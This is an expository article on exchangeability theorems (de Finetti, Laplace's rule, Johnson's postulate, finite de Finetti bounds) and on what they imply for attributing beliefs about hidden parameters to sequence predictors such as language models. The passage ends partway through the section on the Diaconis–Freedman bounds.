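# Exchangeability theorems and the attribution of beliefs to sequence predictors

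## Sequence predictors and the question of what they believe

A sequence predictor is any rule that takes the past items in a sequence and gives a probability distribution for the next one. A forecaster who uses the record of earlier days to announce a chance of rain each morning follows such a rule, and so does a language model, which gives probabilities for the next word of a text. Some sequence predictors refer only to past items, yet their forecasts match at every step those of a reasoner who holds an opinion about some hidden quantity and revises it by Bayes' rule. Exchangeability theorems identify symmetries in a predictor's probabilities that guarantee this match. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved the first of these theorems, and statisticians have long used them to justify their models. More recently, neural network researchers have turned to them to ask whether a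 network that predicts in this way has beliefs about the hidden quantity.

### From single predictions to whole sequences

A predictor's predictive distribution for a particular history is the distribution it gives for the next item after that history. It has one such distribution before any item has appeared, one for each possible first item, one for each possible pair, and so on. The chain rule of probability relates these distributions. For two events, the probability that both occur is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second once the first has occurred. Pierre-Simon Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), illustrated this with three urns, A, B and C, two of which hold only white balls and one only black. The probability of drawing a white ball from C is 2/3. Once a white ball has come out of C, the black urn must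 be A or B, so the probability of a white ball from B drops to 1/2. The probability of white from both is 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3.

The same step, repeated, gives a probability for a sequence of any length:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Every factor on the right is one of the predictor's forecasts. Their product is the predictor's induced joint distribution, which gives each whole sequence a probability. Dividing the probability of a sequence by the probability of the same sequence without its last item recovers the forecast for that item, unless the shorter sequence has probability zero.

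For infinite sequences, the product has no last factor, so a further result is needed. By the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, any choice of predictive distributions determines exactly one probability law over infinite sequences with those distributions as its successive forecasts. Fortini and Petrone (2024) note in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, a review of the approach to statistics that starts from predictions, that this choice is formally unconstrained. A predictor therefore induces a joint distribution however erratic it is, so the existence of that distribution is no evidence of anything resembling belief, and any such evidence must come from the distribution's shape.

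### Laplace's rule and exchangeability

A very simple predictor will serve as the running example. After h heads in n tosses of a coin, Laplace's rule gives heads the probability

(h + 1)/(n + 2)

on the next toss. Before any toss this is 1/2. After one head it is 2/3, after two heads in two tosses 3/4, and after ten heads in ten tosses 11/12. Laplace applied the rule, notoriously, to the rising of the sun. Taking five thousand years of history as 1,826,213 days with a sunrise on each, he put the odds on another sunrise at 1,826,214 to 1. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, suggests that no other statement of Laplace's has drawn so much ridicule. Laplace himself, however, went straight on to remark that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what regulates the days and seasons. The rule suits a forecaster who has the count of past outcomes and nothing else to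 go on.

The table below covers the three sequences of three tosses that contain two heads. Each cell gives the probability that the rule assigned at that toss to the outcome that occurred.

| Sequence | First toss | Second toss | Third toss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHT | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| HTH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |
| THH | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/4 | 1/12 |

The individual forecasts differ from row to row, but the products agree. They agree for longer sequences too, and it is easy to see why. The denominators run 2, 3, 4 and so on up to n + 1, whatever the coin does. The successive heads contribute the numerators 1, 2, …, h, and the successive tails contribute 1, 2, …, n − h. Changing the order of the tosses only shuffles the numerators, so every sequence with h heads in n tosses has the probability

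h!(n − h)!/(n + 1)!

where h! stands for the product 1 × 2 × … × h. For HTHH the formula gives 6/120 = 1/20, the value that Zabell obtains by multiplying the successive forecasts.

A sequence is exchangeable when reordering its items does not change its joint probability. An infinite sequence is exchangeable when this holds for its first n items, for every n. For coin flips, this means that the probability of a sequence of a given length depends only on how many heads it contains.

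Plenty of reasonable predictors fail the condition. One example starts at 1/2 and afterwards always gives probability 2/3 to a repetition of the last outcome. It gives HHT probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, but HTH only 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. Less obviously, a predictor can fail even when its forecasts depend only on the counts of heads and tails. If it gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss, 9/10 after a single head and 1/2 after a single tail, then HT has probability 1/2 × 1/10 = 1/20, while TH has 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

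Fortini and Petrone set out an exact test for exchangeability that uses only a predictor's forecasts. A predictor induces an exchangeable sequence if and only if its forecasts do not depend on the order of the history and, after any history, it gives the next two items the same joint probability in either order. Laplace's rule passes this test. After h heads in n tosses, it gives both "heads then tails" and "tails then heads" the probability (h + 1)(n − h + 1)/((n + 2)(n + 3)).

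### Why exchangeable tosses need not be independent

Exchangeability is easy to confuse with independence. Tosses are independent when the probability of each outcome stays the same whatever the other tosses show. A predictor that always gives heads probability 1/2 treats the tosses as independent. It gives each of the eight sequences of three tosses probability 1/8, so its distribution is also exchangeable. But it learns nothing from the tosses, and would still forecast 1/2 after a thousand heads in a row. Laplace's rule does not treat the tosses as independent. It gives HHH probability 1/4 and HHT only 1/12, because the first two heads raise the forecast of a third.

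Laplace distinguished the two cases by whether the same coin is thrown each time. If a coin has landed heads more often than tails, he wrote, we will suspect "a secret cause" in its makeup that favours heads. But if we change the coin at each throw, past throws can't help us predict future ones.

Cosma Shalizi's notebook entry *Exchangeable Random Sequences* (2012) gives an example with two coins, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and another that does so 25 per cent of the time. Somebody picks one of them with equal probability and tosses it repeatedly. Each toss, considered alone, has probability 1/2 of heads. After one head, the odds are 3 to 1 that the coin is the heads-biased one, and the probability of another head is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 5/8. After two heads, the odds are 9 to 1 and the probability is 7/10. In general, after h heads in n tosses, the odds are 3 raised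 to the power 2h − n, which is the surplus of heads over tails, so the order of the tosses makes no difference.

The tosses in this example have no physical effect on one another. They are dependent only in the probabilities of someone who does not know which coin is in use, because for that person each toss gives information about the others. Fortini and Petrone insist on this reading, and illustrate it with an agent who watches draws from an urn of unknown composition. Exchangeability makes the agent's probabilities the same as if somebody had first picked the composition at random and then drawn balls with replacement, even though the composition was actually fixed from the start. Exchangeability describes how the agent uses information and does not specify how the draws came about.

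### The hidden bias

The identity of the coin in Shalizi's example is a latent parameter, an unobserved quantity written θ. Given θ, the items follow a simple known law. Here θ is the coin's probability of heads, or its bias, and the tosses are independent with that probability. The prior is the distribution over θ before any data, which here puts 1/2 on each coin. The posterior is the distribution over θ after the data. Bayes' rule computes it by multiplying the prior probability of each value of θ by the probability of the observed tosses under that value, then rescaling the results to sum to one. After one head, the posterior puts 3/4 on the heads-biased coin and 1/4 on the other. The posterior predictive distribution is the forecast for the next item, obtained by averaging the forecasts under each value of θ, weighted by the posterior. For the next toss, it gives heads the probability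 of 5/8 found above.

Laplace reached his rule by the same route, with a larger range of possible coins. Let θ take any value between 0 and 1, and let the prior be uniform, so that no value is favoured over another. After h heads in n tosses the posterior density is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ, and the probability of heads on the next toss is the average value of θ under that density:

∫ θʰ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dθ ÷ ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ dθ = (h + 1)/(n + 2)

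with both integrals running from 0 to 1. After two heads, for instance, the posterior density is 3θ², and its average is 3/4. The probabilities of whole sequences agree as well. A coin of bias θ produces HHT with probability θ²(1 − θ), and the average of that quantity over the uniform prior is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.

Fortini and Petrone contrast averaging over the posterior with the standard frequentist procedure, which estimates the parameter and plugs the estimate into the model. After two heads in two tosses, the observed frequency of heads is 1, and a forecaster who plugged it in would declare tails impossible. Laplace's rule gives tails a probability of 1/4, because the posterior still gives weight to coins that sometimes land tails.

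A single forecast reveals little about the posterior behind it. After two heads, Laplace's rule gives the next head probability 3/4, but so does someone certain from the start that θ is exactly 3/4. Their forecasts differ over longer sequences. The person who is certain gives two further heads probability 9/16, while Laplace's rule gives 3/4 × 4/5 = 3/5, because another head would raise its forecast again. The theorems therefore concern the joint distribution over whole sequences, which can reveal differences that a single forecast does not.

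### From Laplace's rule to the question of belief

Language models are sequence predictors on a much larger scale. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a model that assigns a probability to each possible next word given the words so far. In practice, language models work with tokens, which are words or parts of words. A transformer language model computes these probabilities with a type of neural network called a transformer. Training adjusts the network's numerical weights as it predicts the next token in very large amounts of text. In-context learning is a trained model's adaptation to examples in its prompt, the text that a user supplies, with no change to its weights.

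Laplace's rule behaves similarly on a smaller scale, since its forecasts change with the tosses while its formula stays fixed. Successful adaptation does not establish what happens inside either predictor. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about language models, whose accuracy alone does not show how the information in a prompt controls their predictions.

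The coin example shows the difficulty. A machine that runs Laplace's rule needs two counters and the ability to add and divide, and its program has no variable for the coin's bias. A second machine might store a fine grid of possible values of the bias θ with a weight on each, update the weights after every toss, and print the weighted average. Its forecasts would match the first machine's to within the error of the grid.

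The 1/12 can also come from a process with no hidden bias. Zabell describes one that the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier studied in 1799. For three draws, there are four urns of three balls each, containing zero, one, two and three balls marked H, with the rest marked T. Someone picks an urn at random and draws all three balls without replacement. HHT can only come from the urn with two H balls, which is picked with probability 1/4. That urn's three possible orders are equally probable, so HHT has probability 1/4 × 1/3 = 1/12. The hidden quantity is the number of H balls in the chosen urn, but every sequence of three draws has the probability that Laplace's rule gives it.

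Three papers bear on what could justify saying that a machine running Laplace's rule has a belief about a hidden bias. Schwarz (2025), in *De Finetti's Gambit*, develops de Finetti's idea that having an opinion about chances is just having suitably symmetrical opinions about outcomes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose conditions that an internal representation must meet to count as belief-like. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, ask what prior and posterior a trained transformer has "internalized", but their method needs only the tokens the transformer generates.

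Attributing beliefs to a sequence predictor can mean either of two claims, which require different evidence. An as-if attribution is the claim that the predictor's outputs match those of an agent with a given prior over θ. An internal attribution is the stronger claim that the predictor's mechanism encodes a distribution over θ and uses it. The integral above establishes the as-if attribution for the machine with two counters. The internal attribution is harder to judge, even for this simple machine, because it stores no distribution, yet the two numbers it stores, h and n, are enough to determine the posterior exactly.

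## De Finetti's theorem for infinite sequences

Laplace began with a uniform prior over the coin's bias and derived a forecasting rule from it. De Finetti's theorem instead begins with the forecasts, assumes nothing about hidden quantities, and yields a prior whenever the induced joint distribution over an infinite sequence is exchangeable. De Finetti first published the theorem in a technical note with almost no philosophy in it. Some years later, in *La prévision* ("Foresight", 1937), he presented the mathematics together with his philosophical interpretation.

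### The theorem for heads and tails

Take a predictor for an endless sequence of coin tosses and suppose that its induced joint distribution P is exchangeable. Then there is exactly one probability distribution μ on the numbers from 0 to 1 such that every sequence of n tosses with h heads has the probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ μ(dθ)

with the integral running from 0 to 1. The expression θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ is the probability of the sequence when the tosses are independent and each lands heads with probability θ. The integral averages this over θ with weights μ. Statisticians call μ the mixing measure, and it plays the part of a prior. The notation μ(dθ) covers smooth distributions, such as the uniform one, and also distributions concentrated on a few points. In the two-coin example from *Exchangeable Random Sequences*, μ puts 1/2 on θ = 3/4 and 1/2 on θ = 1/4, so the integral is a sum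 of two terms.

The same μ must work for sequences of every length. The converse follows directly because, for any μ, the right-hand side depends on the tosses only through h and n and so gives an exchangeable distribution. Exchangeable predictors of infinite binary sequences therefore correspond one to one with priors over a coin's bias.

Bayes' rule follows by division. Since a forecast is the ratio of two sequence probabilities, heads after a given history has the probability

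∫ θʰ⁺¹(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ μ(dθ) ÷ ∫ θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ μ(dθ)

This is the average of θ under the posterior that Bayes' rule produces from μ. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, a primer for economists, stresses that the prior here is a conclusion, not an assumption. However, the theorem requires an infinite sequence, since a finite exchangeable sequence may have no such prior.

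### The proof from an urn

Schwarz gives a short proof, which he takes from Persi Diaconis and David Freedman, and which consists mostly of counting. Fix a sequence of n tosses with h heads, and imagine that the tossing goes on to some much larger number N. Let K be the number of heads among all N tosses. The predictor's joint distribution gives each value of K a probability, so

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(x₁, …, xₙ | K) × P(K)

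with the sum running over all values of K from 0 to N.

Exchangeability supplies the conditional probabilities. All sequences of N tosses with K heads have the same probability, so once K is given they are equally likely. There are C(N, K) of them, where C(N, K) is the number of ways to choose which K of the N tosses land heads. A sequence that begins with the given n tosses must fit its other K − h heads into the other N − n tosses, which it can do in C(N − n, K − h) ways. Hence

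P(x₁, …, xₙ | K) = C(N − n, K − h) / C(N, K)

The same formula gives the probability of the given outcomes, in the given order, in n draws without replacement from an urn of N balls, K marked H and the rest T. Everything up to this point is exact for any N larger than n.

As N grows, removing a few balls has less effect on the proportions in the urn. If 60 per cent of the balls are marked H, the probability of HHT is 0.1667 with ten balls, 0.1459 with a hundred and 0.1442 with a thousand. Drawing with replacement would give 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. In general, as N grows and K/N approaches θ, the ratio above approaches θʰ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʰ.

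For each N, the weights P(K) form a distribution over the proportion K/N. It remains to show that these distributions converge as N grows. By the argument so far, the average of (K/N)ⁿ approaches the predictor's probability for n heads in a row, which does not depend on N. So the average of every power of the proportion converges, and since the proportions lie in a bounded interval, the distributions converge too. Their limit is μ, and the sum becomes the integral in the theorem.

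Laplace's rule gives each sequence with K heads in N tosses probability K!(N − K)!/(N + 1)!. There are N!/(K!(N − K)!) such sequences, so the total probability of K heads is 1/(N + 1) for every K. As N grows, the equally spaced proportions 0, 1/N, 2/N, …, 1 fill the interval evenly, and the weights converge to the uniform prior. Thomas Bayes argued in much the same way. *W. E. Johnson's "Sufficientness" Postulate* (Zabell 1984) recounts that Bayes took equal probabilities for all numbers of successes to express complete ignorance about an event, and inferred the uniform distribution from them.

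### What θ stands for

In the proof θ appears as the limit of K/N, the frequency of heads in the long run, and μ is the distribution of that frequency under the predictor's own joint distribution. A short calculation shows why the frequency should settle at all. For N smaller than M, the mean squared difference between the proportion of heads in the first N tosses and in the first M is

(1/N − 1/M) × (P(H) − P(HH))

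For Laplace's rule, P(H) − P(HH) is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The mean squared change in the proportion of heads between the hundredth toss and any later one is therefore below 1/600, so the typical change is at most about 0.04. The changes shrink towards zero later in the sequence. A longer argument shows that the proportion converges with probability one.

That probability is the predictor's. Poirier notes that the theorem commits a person with exchangeable opinions to being practically certain that the limit exists "in his/her personal world", though it may not exist in the physical world. The two-coin predictor shows how much a predictor's expectations can differ from what happens. Its joint distribution gives probability one to a long-run frequency of either 3/4 or 1/4. Suppose that the actual tosses land heads 60 per cent of the time. As the surplus of heads grows, the odds on the heads-biased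 coin grow with it, so the forecast rises to 3/4 and remains too high. These poor forecasts are consistent with the theorem, because the predictor gave such sequences probability zero from the outset.

Fortini and Petrone also state that, for an exchangeable sequence, the predictive distributions converge to θ, the same limit as the observed frequencies, again with probability one under the predictor's own distribution. With Laplace's rule, the difference between forecast and frequency goes to zero on every sequence, even on sequences that the uniform prior makes very improbable, because the forecast (h + 1)/(n + 2) never differs from the observed frequency h/n by more than 1/(n + 2).

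The theorem does not require θ to be something that exists before the first toss, like the composition of a coin. An urn scheme named after the mathematician George Pólya shows why. The urn starts with one white ball and one black ball. At each step somebody draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. After h white draws out of n, the urn holds h + 1 white balls among n + 2, so the probability of drawing white next is the same as in Laplace's rule. The proportion of white balls converges in each run, but the limit varies from run to run, and over many runs the limits follow the uniform distribution. Nothing in the urn at the start corresponds to the limit of a particular run, which the early draws largely determine. Yet no record of the colours, however long, could distinguish this urn from a coin whose bias somebody had picked uniformly at random beforehand. De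 Finetti, who denied that objective chances exist, regarded θ as a mathematical fiction.

### Why only one prior fits

For a run of n heads, the theorem's formula reduces to

P(n heads in a row) = ∫ θⁿ μ(dθ)

The right-hand side is the nth moment of μ, the average of the nth power of θ. The predictor's probabilities for unbroken runs of heads are therefore the moments of its prior. These moments determine the prior uniquely, because it is a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. They fix the average of every polynomial in θ, and since polynomials can approximate any continuous function on the interval arbitrarily well, they also fix the average of every continuous function. Only one distribution has those averages.

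Laplace's rule gives n heads in a row the probability 1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1). This equals the integral of θⁿ from 0 to 1, which is the nth moment of the uniform distribution. Since every moment agrees, the mixing measure must be uniform. That is why averaging θ²(1 − θ) over the uniform prior gave the same probability for HHT, 1/12, as multiplying the rule's forecasts.

The probabilities of runs of heads also determine the probability of every other sequence. For instance, the probability of HHT is the probability of HH minus the probability of HHH, and similar subtractions give the rest. Poirier points out that an arbitrary joint distribution over N tosses takes 2ᴺ − 1 numbers to specify, while an exchangeable one takes only N. For ten tosses, exchangeability reduces the count from 1,023 to 10.

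### How many forecasts it takes to find the prior

A single forecast does not determine the prior, since the forecast before any data is only the mean of μ. The table compares four exchangeable predictors along a run of heads. Three have already appeared. The fourth, in the third row, is another mixture of two equally probable coins, with biases 1/2 − 1/√12 and 1/2 + 1/√12, or about 0.211 and 0.789.

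| Prior over θ | No tosses | After H | After HH | After HHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Half on 1/4, half on 3/4 | 1/2 | 5/8 | 7/10 | 41/56 |
| Half on 0.211, half on 0.789 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 7/9 |
| Uniform (Laplace's rule) | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 4/5 |

All four predictors agree before the first toss. Laplace's rule and the predictor that always gives 1/2 differ after one head. The predictor that splits its prior equally between biases of 0.211 and 0.789 gives every sequence of three tosses the same probability as Laplace's rule, including 1/12 for HHT, because the first three moments of its prior are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, the same as those of the uniform distribution. A person who had only the three-toss probabilities could not tell whether the prior covers every bias evenly or excludes all but two. The two predictors' forecasts first differ at the fourth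 toss, and then only slightly.

A prior on m possible biases, with the biases and their probabilities suitably chosen, matches Laplace's rule on every sequence of up to 2m − 1 tosses, so ten biases are enough to match it for nineteen tosses. Forecasts up to any fixed length therefore restrict the prior's moments but cannot identify the uniform prior; identifying it requires histories of every length. If exchangeability is given, histories made only of heads are enough, but establishing exchangeability from the forecasts requires all the other histories too.

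Even when all the forecasts are known, the prior can be described in more than one way. For example, we can replace the bias θ with its square, φ = θ², without changing any forecast. Heads then has probability √φ, and the uniform prior over θ becomes the density 1/(2√φ) over φ, which is highest near zero. Calling Laplace's prior "flat", or neutral between possible coins, therefore describes the scale as well as the predictor.

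There is little freedom beyond this. Fortini, Ladelli and Regazzini (2000), in *Exchangeability, Predictive Distributions and Parametric Models*, note that any information in the sequence that makes the items independent with a common distribution must be the same as the information in the limiting frequencies, apart from events of probability zero. A hidden variable from outside the sequence can, however, carry extra detail. If the coin with bias 3/4 might be either red or blue, the forecasts depend on the combined prior probability of the two colours, and any split of it between red and blue fits the forecasts.

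### Outcomes of other kinds

The theorem does not depend on there being only two outcomes. For a die or any other source with k possible outcomes, θ becomes a list of k probabilities p₁, …, pₖ that sum to one. A sequence in which the outcomes occur n₁, …, nₖ times has probability

∫ p₁^n₁ × … × pₖ^nₖ μ(dp)

where μ is now a distribution over such lists. For measurements on a continuous scale, no finite list is long enough in general, and a whole probability distribution F takes the place of θ. The probability that the first item falls in a set A₁, the second in A₂, and so on up to Aₙ is

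∫ F(A₁) × … × F(Aₙ) μ(dF)

The predictor's joint distribution is the same as if someone had picked F at random from μ and then drawn every item independently from F. F also generalises the long-run frequency, because it is the limit of the empirical distribution, which is the proportion of observed items that fall in each set.

De Finetti treated real-valued items in the 1930s. Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, extended the theorem to outcomes in any compact Hausdorff space, a broad class of topological spaces that includes finite sets and closed intervals. Some such condition is necessary, because Lester Dubins and David Freedman showed in 1979 that the representation can fail when the outcome space is arbitrary. Alam (2020), in *Generalizing the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage Theorem*, proved the theorem for any Hausdorff space, meaning one in which any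 two distinct points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods, provided that the distribution of a single item meets a technical regularity condition. A predictor with a finite list of possible outcomes meets all these conditions.

Poirier doubts the practical value of the general version, since hardly anyone can form an opinion about all possible distributions on the real line. Stronger symmetries narrow the possibilities. Suppose that a predictor's joint density for any number of real-valued items depends only on the sum of their squares, so that rotating the list of items as a vector leaves the density unchanged. Then F must be a normal distribution with mean zero, and only its variance remains unknown. This symmetry implies the form of the model as well as the existence of a prior.

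### Recognising exchangeability from the forecasts

The test applied earlier to Laplace's rule requires that the order of the history not affect the predictions, and that the next two items be equally probable in either order. Fortini and colleagues proved that these two conditions together are equivalent to exchangeability, ignoring histories of probability zero. Their result generalises one that de Finetti published for binary sequences in 1952.

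Looking two items ahead is enough because any reordering can be produced by a series of swaps between neighbours, and each swap leaves the probability of the sequence unchanged. The condition on the next two items ensures that a swap does not change the probability of the sequence up to and including the swapped pair. The condition on histories ensures that every later forecast also stays the same. The probability of the whole sequence is the product of these probabilities, so it is unchanged too.

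Neither condition implies the other, and Fortini and colleagues give a counterexample in each direction. One is a forecaster who gives heads probability 1/2 on the first two tosses and the observed frequency of heads from then on. The forecasts don't depend on the order of past tosses. But after a single tail, the forecaster gives "tails then heads" probability 1/2 × 0 = 0 and "heads then tails" probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so no prior over the coin's bias yields these forecasts.

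The other counterexample gives heads probability 1/2 on the first toss. On every later toss, it gives heads probability 3/4 if the first toss was heads and 1/4 if it was tails. At every point, the next two tosses are as likely to be HT as TH. But the forecast for heads is 3/4 after HT and 1/4 after TH, so it depends on the order of the past tosses.

Fortini and colleagues also use the conditions to correct a formula they find in many textbooks. The formula is for counts, such as the number of calls that arrive in an hour, that follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown mean θ. The textbooks give each positive θ the weight 1/√θ. These weights have an infinite total, so they are not a genuine prior, but Bayes' rule still turns them into a forecast for every count after the first. The condition on the next two items, applied to the first two counts, determines the relative probabilities of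 the possible values of the first count. The relative probability of a value x falls only about as fast as 1/√x, so the sum over all values is infinite and these cannot be probabilities. Therefore, no forecast for the first count makes the textbook rule exchangeable under the standard axioms of probability.

### Johnson's postulate and the Dirichlet priors

Exchangeability guarantees that a prior exists but does not determine its shape. The Cambridge philosopher W. E. Johnson found a further condition on forecasts that restricts the prior to one family. Johnson had described exchangeability in 1924, before de Finetti's work appeared, calling it the "permutation postulate". His further condition appeared in a posthumous 1932 article that only sketched the proof, and Zabell later supplied a complete one. The statistician I. J. Good named the condition the "sufficientness postulate" to distinguish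 it from the statistical notion of sufficiency.

Suppose that each item falls into one of k categories. Under the postulate, the forecast for a category depends only on how many past items fell into it and on how many items there were in total. How the other items divide among the other categories makes no difference. If there are at least three categories, the infinite sequence is exchangeable, every finite sequence has positive probability and the items are not independent, then the forecast for category j must be

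(nⱼ + αⱼ)/(n + α)

where nⱼ is the number of past items in category j, the αⱼ are positive constants and α is their sum. The prior behind these forecasts is a Dirichlet distribution, with a density proportional to the product of the powers pⱼ^(αⱼ − 1). Setting every αⱼ to 1 gives Laplace's rule for k categories. With three colours, and red, red and blue observed so far, it gives red 3/6, blue 2/6 and green 1/6.

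The crucial step in the proof is to show that the forecast for a category rises by the same amount with each additional item in it. Suppose two histories of equal length differ in a single item, which is blue in one and red in the other. Forecasts for all colours must sum to one and, by the postulate, the forecast for green is the same in both histories, so replacing the blue item with a red one raises the forecast for red by as much as it lowers the forecast for blue. If the number of green items can vary, the count of blue can change while the count of red stays fixed, and this equality must hold at every combination of counts. All the steps are therefore equal, and the forecast is a linear function of the count.

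This argument fails with only two categories. The number of tails is always the total minus the number of heads, so every exchangeable predictor of coin tosses satisfies the postulate trivially. For example, the mixture of coins at 1/4 and 3/4 satisfies it, but its prior is not a Dirichlet distribution. For coins, one must assume directly that the forecast is linear in the number of heads. The prior is then a beta distribution, which is the two-category Dirichlet and includes Laplace's uniform prior as a special case.

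With three or more categories, the postulate is a substantive restriction, and some reasonable predictors violate it. Suppose balls are drawn with replacement from a bag that is equally likely to be of two types. The first type holds red, blue and green balls in the proportions 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the second in the proportions 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If the first ball is green, it is no evidence about the type, so the forecast for red stays at 3/8. If it is blue, it favours the second type by two to one, and the forecast for red falls to 1/3. The postulate requires these two forecasts to be equal, because each follows one draw and no reds.

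Rudolf Carnap and his students, unaware of Johnson's article, rediscovered much of this in the decades after Johnson's death, as part of a programme to base inductive reasoning on logic. *On Johnson's "sufficientness" postulates for features-sampling models* (2021) reviews later versions for populations with an unlimited number of species. Johnson himself did not think the postulate suited every problem, and Good pointed out that it ignores how many categories have turned up once, how many twice, and so on. Suppose a naturalist on an island with a hundred possible butterfly species applies Laplace's rule for a hundred categories. The probability that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is 90/110 after catching ten butterflies of ten different species, and 99/110 after catching ten of one species. Most people would expect new species to be more likely after the varied catch, but the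 rule makes them less likely. Good addressed this by averaging over several Dirichlet priors with different constants, which keeps the forecasts exchangeable but lets the variety of the catch influence them.

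## Finite sequences and finite memory

De Finetti's theorem assumes an infinite sequence. A finite exchangeable sequence, such as cards dealt without replacement from a shuffled pack, may not correspond to any prior over θ. A predictor with a fixed amount of memory can almost never remain exchangeable forever.

### Two balls in an urn

An urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. "Red then black" and "black then red" each have probability 1/2, while two reds and two blacks each have probability 0. Swapping the draws leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the draws are exchangeable. Suppose that a prior μ over the probability θ of red produced these numbers. The averages of θ² and (1 − θ)² would then both be 0, so μ would have to put all its weight on θ = 0 and also all its weight on θ = 1, which is impossible. Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis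 (2024), in *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy*, credit the example to a 1977 article by Diaconis.

Kerns and Székely (2006), in *Definetti's Theorem for Abstract Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, trace the failure to correlation. If the forecasts come from a prior over θ, the covariance of any two draws equals the variance of θ, which cannot be negative. A forecaster with such a prior therefore never lowers the forecast for red after seeing a red ball. Someone who knows that the two-ball urn holds one red ball lowers it from 1/2 to 0. The drop is smaller with a pack of cards. The top card is red with probability 26/52, and if it is red, the next is red with probability 25/51. These forecasts are correct and exchangeable over the whole pack, but no prior over θ produces them.

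A Bayesian description still exists, but with a different hidden quantity. The urn step in the proof of de Finetti's theorem does not require an infinite sequence. It shows that every exchangeable distribution over n draws is a mixture of the distributions produced by emptying urns of n balls without replacement. The unique weights are the probabilities of K, the total number of reds, so the forecaster behaves exactly as if updating a prior over K. But because K is only a count of the draws themselves, a prior over K is an opinion about how the draws will come out and need not correspond to any opinion about a bias that governs them.

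### When a sequence could be longer

The two-ball urn does not allow a third draw. A finite exchangeable sequence is extendible to N items if it could be the start of an exchangeable sequence of that length, and infinitely extendible if it could be the start of an endless one. A finite exchangeable sequence of coin tosses has a prior over θ exactly when it is infinitely extendible. If it is infinitely extendible, de Finetti's theorem gives the prior. Conversely, if it has a prior, it can be extended endlessly by drawing θ once from that prior and continuing to toss a coin with that bias.

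In an exchangeable sequence of three draws, every pair would have the same distribution as the first pair. The two-ball urn would then require each of three balls to differ in colour from both of the others, which two colours cannot achieve. More generally, as Konstantopoulos and Yuan (2015), in *On the extendibility of finitely exchangeable probability measures*, point out, emptying an urn that holds both colours never gives an extendible sequence. The correlation shows why. If N exchangeable items each have variance σ² and each pair has correlation ρ, their sum has variance

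Nσ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The variance of the sum of N exchangeable variables with pairwise correlation ρ cannot be negative, so ρ is at least −1/(N − 1). Drawing all n balls from an urn without replacement gives a correlation of exactly −1/(n − 1), so the sequence cannot be extended by even one item and remain exchangeable. An exchangeable sequence with a correlation of −0.05 can have at most 21 items, and an infinite one cannot have a negative correlation.

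Even if the draws are positively correlated, there may be no prior over θ that reproduces their probabilities. Suppose somebody flips a fair coin to choose between an urn of three black balls and an urn of two red balls and one black, then draws all three balls from the chosen urn one at a time. Each draw is red with probability 1/3, and any two draws are both red with probability 1/6. The correlation is positive because 1/6 is more than 1/3 × 1/3. But all three draws are red with probability 0. A prior over θ could match that only by putting all its weight on θ = 0, which would make two reds impossible too.

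Konstantopoulos and Yuan give a necessary and sufficient condition for extendibility that holds for a broad class of outcome spaces. It uses bounded rules that score lists of n items. For a list of N items, the score is averaged over every way of picking n of them. The n-item sequence is extendible to N items if and only if, for every such rule, the absolute value of its expected score is no larger than the largest absolute average that lists of N items can reach. In the two-ball case, suppose a pair scores 1 if its colours differ and 0 otherwise. The expected score is 1, but among three balls of two colours at most two of the three pairs differ, so the average cannot exceed 2/3 and the sequence cannot be extended to three balls.

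The share of finite exchangeable distributions that are infinitely extendible shrinks very quickly with length, according to a result of G. R. Wood described in the notes *deFinetti's Theorem Part II*. If all ways of assigning probabilities to the totals K = 0, 1, …, n count equally, the share is 2/3 for two tosses, 3/10 for three and about two in a hundred million for ten. Exchangeability over ten tosses therefore implies very little by itself about a prior over θ. However, nobody picks predictors at random from these distributions, and Laplace's rule, which makes every total equally probable, is infinitely extendible at every length.

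Whether a finite exchangeable sequence can be extended to an infinite one can also depend on the exact form of its distribution. *On rigidity of infinite exchangeable sequences* (2026) considers lists of two or more real numbers whose joint density falls off exponentially in (|x₁|^q + … + |x_d|^q)^(1/q). These lists have an infinite exchangeable extension if and only if q is at least 1.

### How close the start of a long sequence comes

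As an urn grows, a few draws without replacement come to look like coin tosses, and Diaconis and Freedman measured how closely in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). They compared the first k items of an exchangeable sequence of n items with the nearest mixture of independent, identically distributed sequences, which is the kind of distribution that a prior over θ produces. Their distance is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it runs from 0 to 2. If each item has c possible values, the distance is at most

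2ck/n

and whatever the number of possible values, it is at most

k(k − 1)/n

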